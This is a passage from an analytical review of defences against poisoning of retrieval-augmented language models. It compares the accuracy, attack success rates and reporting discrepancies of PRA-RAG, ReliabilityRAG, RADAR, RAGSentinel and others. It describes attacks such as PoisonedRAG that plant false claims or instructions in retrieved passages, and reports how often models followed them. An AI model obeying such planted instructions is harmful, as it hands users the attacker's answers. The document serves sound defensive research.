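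The fall in ASR also overstates what the user gains. With Vicuna-7B on Natural Questions, the ASR fell by 44 points but accuracy under attack rose by only 18. The share of questions that got neither the right answer nor the attacker's rose from 24 to 50 per cent. Some of these responses may be "I don't know", which does little harm, and others may be new mistakes, but the paper doesn't separate them. The gain was larger with Mistral-7B, where the ASR fell by 45 points and accuracy rose by 36.

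Tan and colleagues also ran five other defences and conclude that PRA-RAG performs best overall and has higher accuracy. One of the five, RAGForensics, uses a language model to judge the retrieved passages over several rounds and filter out suspicious ones. The next table averages the paper's figures over the three question sets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and ASR.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
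|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58 / 25 / 37 | 65 / 30 / 40 |
| RobustRAG | 62 / 63 / 15 | 50 / 37 / 8 |
| InstructRAG | 39 / 24 / 17 | 39 / 17 / 14 |
| Astute RAG | 47 / 43 / 6 | 53 / 44 / 21 |
| TrustRAG | 61 / 57 / 7 | 50 / 45 / 6 |
| RAGForensics | 49 / 51 / 7 | 60 / 60 / 4 |
| PRA-RAG | 55 / 54 / 2 | 55 / 55 / 1 |

PRA-RAG had the lowest ASR with both generators, but not the highest accuracy with either. With Mistral-7B, RobustRAG was more accurate than PRA-RAG on every question set, with and without the attack. With Vicuna-7B, RAGForensics was more accurate than PRA-RAG in all the same comparisons, and its ASR was less than four points higher. Choosing PRA-RAG over RAGForensics with Vicuna-7B therefore makes sense only for an operator who considers the attacker's answer worse than an ordinary mistake. With Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG had a better average than RAGForensics on all three measures.

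### Other selectors under a single attack

The table below compares PRA-RAG with four other defences on Natural Questions, with one planted passage that makes a false claim. PRA-RAG used eight retrieved passages, and the others used ten. The planted passage ranked first in the tests of ReliabilityRAG, RobustRAG and RADAR. A dash means the paper gives no ASR for the test.

| Defence | Generator | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
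|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRA-RAG | Mistral-7B | 61 → 60 | 26 → 62 | 46 → 1 |
| PRA-RAG | Vicuna-7B | 67 → 53 | 31 → 49 | 45 → 1 |
| RAGSentinel | Mistral-7B | 71 → 69 | 53 → 63 | 40 → 4 |
| RAGSentinel | Llama-3.1-8B | 78 → 71 | 56 → 68 | 38 → 3 |
| ReliabilityRAG | Mistral-7B | 56 → 60 | 56 → 57 | – |
| ReliabilityRAG | GPT-4o-mini | 67 → 66 | 59 → 64 | – |
| ReliabilityRAG | DeepSeek | 70 → 67 | 57 → 65 | 27 → 11 |
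| RADAR | DeepSeek | 70 → 67 | 57 → 62 | 27 → 10 |
| RobustRAG | GPT-4o-mini | 67 → 60 | 59 → 58 | – |
| RobustRAG | DeepSeek | 70 → 62 | 57 → 57 | 27 → 7 |

The figures for undefended models vary as much as those for defended ones. One planted passage lowered undefended Mistral-7B's accuracy by 35 points in the PRA-RAG tests and by 18 points in the RAGSentinel tests, although both used the PoisonedRAG attack and the Contriever retriever. In the ReliabilityRAG tests, which used Google results, a false claim at rank 1 did not lower the model's accuracy, but one at rank 10 lowered it from 56 to 42 per cent. Shen and colleagues suspect that Mistral-7B gives more weight to whatever comes last in its prompt.

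A defence can add little protection when the generator already resists the attack. GPT-4o-mini lost only eight points to the false claim at rank 1. RobustRAG did not improve its accuracy under this attack, and lowered it by six points when there was no attack. ReliabilityRAG recovered about six points under attack and lost less than one point without it. A planted instruction at rank 1 was much more damaging, reducing the same generator's accuracy on Natural Questions to 31 per cent. ReliabilityRAG raised this to 60 per cent and RobustRAG to 58.

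On RealtimeQA's news questions, ReliabilityRAG's accuracy with GPT-4o-mini was 76 per cent without an attack, against 77 per cent for the undefended system. With a false claim at rank 1, ReliabilityRAG scored 70 per cent and the undefended system 45. This is among the best trade-offs reported in the papers, though the loss without an attack is only one question out of 100.

Chen and colleagues found similar accuracy losses for ReliabilityRAG and RADAR when DeepSeek was the generator. With ten passages, neither defence lost accuracy on RealtimeQA, but both lost about three points on Natural Questions and about five on TriviaQA. In one test on Natural Questions, where the false claim ranked tenth, the undefended system was slightly more accurate even under attack. It scored 66.0 per cent, compared with 65.2 for ReliabilityRAG and 64.8 for RADAR. The defences still reduced the ASR from 13 per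 cent to about 6.

RAGSentinel's utility loss ranged from zero to 15 points over nine combinations of generator and question set, and averaged six, about the same as PRA-RAG's. Quan and colleagues call the loss "negligible" and cite Mistral-7B, which scored 82 per cent on MS MARCO with and without the filter. But with Llama-3.1-8B, the filter lowered accuracy by seven points on Natural Questions, 15 on HotpotQA and 14 on MS MARCO. Losses of this size aren't surprising, because the method always discards half the passages. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, RAGSentinel raised accuracy by 10 to 29 points.

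How much accuracy GuardRAG loses depends on how similar the clean passages are to each other. In the test described earlier, it lost none when they were exact copies and 18 points when they were paraphrases.

### A biography in two sets of tests

Evidence from biographies conflicts on whether selection harms long answers more than short ones, which would be expected because long answers need varied sources. Shen and colleagues had language models write biographies of 50 people and GPT-4o score each for accuracy, relevance and coherence. With ReliabilityRAG, GPT-4o-mini's average score fell from 81.0 to 80.1 out of 100, while the averages for two smaller models each rose by about half a point. RobustRAG, which reduces the passages to keywords, lowered GPT-4o-mini's average by 20 points.

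Chen and colleagues repeated the test with DeepSeek as both writer and judge. ReliabilityRAG scored 70.6 for accuracy, 6.6 points below the undefended system, while RADAR scored 0.6 points below it. Averaging the three criteria, as Shen and colleagues did, gives ReliabilityRAG a similar loss of 6.8 points, so the choice of score doesn't explain the difference from the original result.

ReliabilityRAG's measured loss of accuracy on biographies may be due to chance. In the same table, RADAR's accuracy rose from 76.6 to 84.4 when an attacker planted a false claim at rank 1, and ReliabilityRAG's rose from 70.6 to 75.0 when the claim was at rank 10. A planted falsehood is unlikely to improve a biography, so sampling or judging alone can probably produce differences of several points. ReliabilityRAG's true loss could be anywhere from nothing to well above seven points.

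### When selection raises clean accuracy

A defence can improve answers even when there is no attack, because some of the passages it removes are useless. Shen and colleagues tested ReliabilityRAG without any attack, and with ten passages it scored higher than the undefended system in seven of twelve combinations of generator and task. With fifty passages it scored higher in all twelve, by as much as nine points.

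The likely cause is the step that drops every passage the generator can't answer from. Since few of the retrieved passages contain the answer, most of what the undefended generator receives is a distraction. When Shen and colleagues gave undefended systems fifty passages instead of ten, accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of generator and question set. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on RealtimeQA, for example, fell from 77 to 71 per cent.

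Some of ReliabilityRAG's gain with fifty passages comes from comparing it with a system given too many passages. Its average gain on the three question sets was 4.5 points over an undefended system with fifty passages, but only 2.0 points over whichever undefended system did better, with ten passages or with fifty. With GPT-4o-mini on RealtimeQA, the undefended system with ten passages and ReliabilityRAG with fifty both scored 77 per cent.

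PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel have no step that checks whether a passage is useful, and neither raised clean accuracy in any of their 15 combined comparisons, though RAGSentinel tied once. This fits the explanation, although the generators and the retrieval also differed. Measuring ReliabilityRAG's clean accuracy with its relevance filter but without the contradiction graph would test the explanation further. If the gain remained, an operator could get it without any defence against poisoning.

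The benefit of filtering may also shrink as generators improve. DeepSeek, a much larger model than the others, was as accurate with fifty passages as with ten, or slightly more so, on all four tasks. It seems to ignore irrelevant passages without a filter. On those tasks, neither ReliabilityRAG nor RADAR beat the undefended system when there was no attack. A generator like this gains little when a filter removes irrelevant passages, but it can still get an answer wrong if the filter removes a good passage.

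The evidence is mixed on whether keeping more passages reduces the accuracy PRA-RAG loses. Under the PoisonedRAG attack, with twelve passages retrieved, enlarging the subset from three to five raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52 to 72 per cent on Natural Questions and from 66 to 82 per cent on MS MARCO. The same change lowered Vicuna-7B's accuracy from 51 to 47 per cent on Natural Questions and from 76 to 60 per cent on MS MARCO. Tan and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for these settings. In RAGSentinel, which keeps half of the passages it retrieves, retrieving eighteen passages instead of eight raised accuracy under attack on Natural Questions from 60 to 71 per cent, and the ASR stayed at 5 per cent or below.

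### The same defence in different hands

The figures for each new defence come from the people who designed it, so reruns by other teams are valuable. PRA-RAG is not tested in the papers on ReliabilityRAG, RADAR and RAGSentinel, but several older defences are tested in more than one paper. The table shows the change in clean accuracy, in points, that each of these older defences caused with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions.

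| Defence | PRA-RAG tests | ReliabilityRAG tests | RAGSentinel tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | +6 | −10 | −7 |
| InstructRAG | −23 | +8 | +1 |
| Astute RAG | −13 | 0 | −2 |
| TrustRAG | +4 | – | +5 |

The papers report similar results for TrustRAG, but their results for InstructRAG differ by 31 points, and they reach different conclusions about whether it helps. Astute RAG did worse still with DeepSeek, with 27 per cent accuracy on Natural Questions, against 70 for the undefended system. The papers used different passages and prompts, and a defence that relies on the generator following long instructions is probably sensitive to both. The accuracy a defence loses in one setting is therefore a poor guide to what it will lose in another. The variation between papers is larger than PRA-RAG's loss in any of its own tests, so another team could well find that PRA-RAG loses no accuracy,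 or that it loses 20 points.

These reruns are not fully independent either, because each team was promoting its own defence and had little reason to tune the others. Results that favour a rival are therefore more convincing, and Chen and colleagues report several. On Natural Questions with ten passages, ReliabilityRAG was more accurate than their own defence, RADAR, both without an attack and in all four tests with one.

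### Discrepancies in PRA-RAG's figures

Tan and colleagues report PRA-RAG's clean accuracy twice, once beside its results under four attacks and once beside the other defences. Both tables use the same number of passages and the same subset size. Three of the six figures for Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B are identical and one differs by a single point, but the other two differ widely:

| | Undefended | PRA-RAG, beside other defences | PRA-RAG, beside four attacks |
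|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MS MARCO | 73 | 63 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 55 | 49 | 38 |

Depending on which table is right, Vicuna-7B therefore loses either ten or two points of utility on MS MARCO, and Mistral-7B loses either six or 17 on HotpotQA. The two discrepancies nearly cancel out, so the average loss over the six cases is about six points either way.

The paper's best-known result is also hard to trace. The abstract gives an accuracy of 71 per cent with an ASR of 1 per cent, and the introduction attributes this result to MS MARCO. No row in its tables has both figures. The nearest is Vicuna-7B under CorruptRAG, with an accuracy of 71 per cent and an ASR of 0 per cent.

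Oddly, the defended system was also more accurate under attack than without one in 26 of the 72 combinations of generator, question set and attack. On MS MARCO, Mistral-7B scored 57 per cent with no attack and between 59 and 65 per cent under the four attacks, and Llama3-8B showed the same pattern. CorruptRAG passages mention the true answer, which might help a little, but PoisonedRAG passages are written to hide it. RobustRAG and RAGForensics also did better under attack on MS MARCO with Mistral-7B. Perhaps the clean and attacked runs used different questions. If so, the systems' clean scores can still be compared with each other, but not with scores under attack.

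A second run gives an idea of the noise. Tan and colleagues' test of the effect of sampling included a case with eight passages and subsets of three. The system doesn't sample in that case, so it should repeat the main experiment. They give the share of poisoned passages as 10 per cent, which would round down to zero passages out of eight, but the certified deviation is close to its value with one poisoned passage. With Mistral-7B, accuracy on Natural Questions was 70 per cent in this run and 62 per cent in the main one. On HotpotQA, the attack success rate was 12 per cent instead of 3 per cent.

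The paper doesn't state how many questions it used. In that second run, every accuracy and ASR for eight and sixteen passages is an even percentage, as would happen with 50 questions. Tan and colleagues average each result over ten runs, but repeating a test on the same questions doesn't show how the system would do on others.

### Small samples and model judges

Other papers state their sample sizes. Quan and colleagues used 100 questions from each dataset, while Shen and colleagues used 100 from RealtimeQA and 500 each from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. For a system that answers 60 per cent of questions correctly, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 questions and about four with 500.

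Comparing two systems on the same questions is more precise, because only the questions on which they differ affect the result. If two systems differ on about 20 of 100 questions and one is ahead by a single question, the margin of error on the difference is about nine points. On that assumption, ReliabilityRAG's one-point loss on RealtimeQA could be anything from a ten-point loss to an eight-point gain. The large falls in ASR exceed this margin, but most of the small losses in utility do not.

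Using language models as judges adds another source of error. Tan and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both use GPT-4o to decide whether an answer is correct. To check that their results didn't depend on the judge, Shen and colleagues turned RealtimeQA into a multiple-choice test with one right answer and four wrong ones, which a program can mark. They planted an instruction at rank 1, 5 or 10 and used Mistral-7B. ReliabilityRAG scored between 65 and 70 per cent, RobustRAG between 50 and 65, and the undefended system between 19 and 51. The judge therefore doesn't explain ReliabilityRAG's lead under attack. The multiple-choice results don't cover clean accuracy, where the differences are smaller and a judge's mistakes matter more.

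Published figures can also contain transcription errors. In one test by Chen and colleagues, with fifty passages from Natural Questions, RobustRAG has an accuracy of 62.0 per cent and an ASR of 66.0 per cent. The two can add up to more than 100 because a response that mentions both the correct answer and the attacker's counts towards each, but an ASR of 6.6 per cent seems more likely given RobustRAG's results elsewhere in the paper.

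### Newer generators without a filter

The most recent models in these experiments show little sign that they can recognise poisoned passages by themselves. If they could, selecting passages would add less protection. Chen and colleagues inserted one instruction at rank 1 among ten passages and tested three large models. The table gives the ASR, in per cent, without a defence and with RADAR.

| Generator | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
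|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 → 16 | 31 → 10 | 51 → 33 |
| DeepSeek | 74 → 11 | 84 → 8 | 88 → 32 |
| Grok-4-fast | 79 → 9 | 86 → 8 | 89 → 19 |

Grok-4-fast, the newest of the three generators (xAI, 2025), followed the planted instruction most often, and GPT-4o, from 2024, followed it least often. A generator's age or general ability is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists such instructions. Even GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer to about a third of the questions in two of the sets and half in the other.

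Chen and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for GPT-4o and Grok-4-fast on these three question sets, so their results there show the protection gained but not the accuracy lost. On their benchmark of questions whose answers change over time, RADAR's clean accuracy was 61 per cent with GPT-4o and 57 per cent with Grok-4-fast, compared with 56 and 44 per cent for the undefended systems. Part of that gain may come from RADAR's stricter final prompt rather than from its passage selection.

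The newest generator tested with PRA-RAG, GPT-5-mini, also dates from 2025. With the defence, its clean accuracy was 51 per cent on Natural Questions, 58 on MS MARCO and 49 on HotpotQA, and PoisonedRAG succeeded on 4, 0 and 9 per cent of the questions. Tan and colleagues don't report how GPT-5-mini does without PRA-RAG, so we don't know how much accuracy it loses or how much protection it gains. They give undefended results for only two of the six generators, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B.

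The clean scores suggest that some accuracy was lost. With PRA-RAG, GPT-5-mini was less accurate on Natural Questions than Mistral-7B, a far smaller and older model, and on MS MARCO it was 20 points behind GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-5-mini received only the text that Llama3-8B had decoded from the average. If that text contains no answer, a careful model may follow the prompt and reply "I don't know", whereas an older one would guess from memory. Testing GPT-5-mini on the same questions without the defence would show whether the defence or the prompt caused the low scores.

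These results may not hold for the frontier models of late 2026. Developers may have trained those models to distrust instructions in retrieved text, which would reduce the gain from any filter. That training would not solve the problem of false claims, because even a capable model cannot distinguish a true claim about last week's news from a planted one.

### The share of questions that must be under attack

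An operator pays the utility cost on unattacked questions and receives the benefit only on attacked ones, so the exchange depends on how common attacks are. Let L be the utility cost, G the rise in accuracy under attack, and a the share of questions for which the system retrieves a poisoned passage. The defence gains as many correct answers as it loses when

(1 − a)L = aG, so that a = L / (L + G)

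With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, PRA-RAG loses one point and gains 36, so the break-even share is 1/37, or 2.7 per cent. With Vicuna-7B, it loses 14 points and gains 18, so the share is 14/32, or 44 per cent. These shares are calculated from the figures of Tan and colleagues, who do not calculate a break-even point.

The formula treats all wrong answers alike. For many operators, an answer chosen by an attacker is worse than an ordinary mistake, because it may send a customer to a fraudulent site or a patient to the wrong medicine. If each such answer counts as w further errors, and D is the fall in ASR, the break-even share becomes

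a = L / (L + G + wD)

The table gives the break-even share for PRA-RAG with w set to 0, 1 and 10.

| Generator and questions | No extra weight | One further error | Ten further errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 2.7% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 23% | 8.5% | 1.3% |
| Vicuna-7B, Natural Questions | 44% | 18% | 3.0% |
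| Vicuna-7B, MS MARCO | 23% | 13% | 2.8% |
| Vicuna-7B, HotpotQA | 16% | 6.8% | 1.1% |

Suppose that a system using Vicuna-7B receives 10,000 questions like those in Natural Questions, and 100 of them are under attack. PRA-RAG would lose 1,386 correct answers on the unattacked questions. On the attacked ones, it would gain 18 correct answers and prevent 44 of the attacker's. This is a net loss of about 31 correct answers for each attacker's answer prevented. With Mistral-7B, PRA-RAG would lose 99 correct answers, gain 36 and prevent 45 of the attacker's, a net loss of 1.4 correct answers for each one prevented.

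All the uncertainty in the scores carries over to these shares. If the clean accuracies from PRA-RAG's other table are correct, the break-even share with no extra weight rises from 23 to 46 per cent for Mistral-7B on HotpotQA and falls from 23 to 6 per cent for Vicuna-7B on MS MARCO. Even in the most favourable case, Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the break-even share would rise from 2.7 to 12 per cent if the true utility loss were five points instead of one, which is well within the likely error.

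Break-even shares for other selectors span a similar range. ReliabilityRAG with GPT-4o-mini on RealtimeQA breaks even when about 4 per cent of queries are attacked with a false claim at rank 1. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, it improved accuracy both with and without that attack, so it helps at any share. RAGSentinel with Llama-3.1-8B on MS MARCO lost 14 points without an attack and gained 11 under PoisonedRAG, so its break-even share is 56 per cent. RADAR lowered accuracy on Natural Questions both without an attack and with a false claim at rank 10, so it has no break-even share unless the attacker's answers are given extra weight.

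The share of questions under attack depends on how many questions an attacker has targeted and how often people ask them. If one question makes up 5 per cent of those asked on a company's help page, a single planted passage that reaches the retrieved set for that question puts 5 per cent of the traffic under attack. By the unweighted figures for Natural Questions, that would be enough to justify PRA-RAG with Mistral-7B but not with Vicuna-7B.
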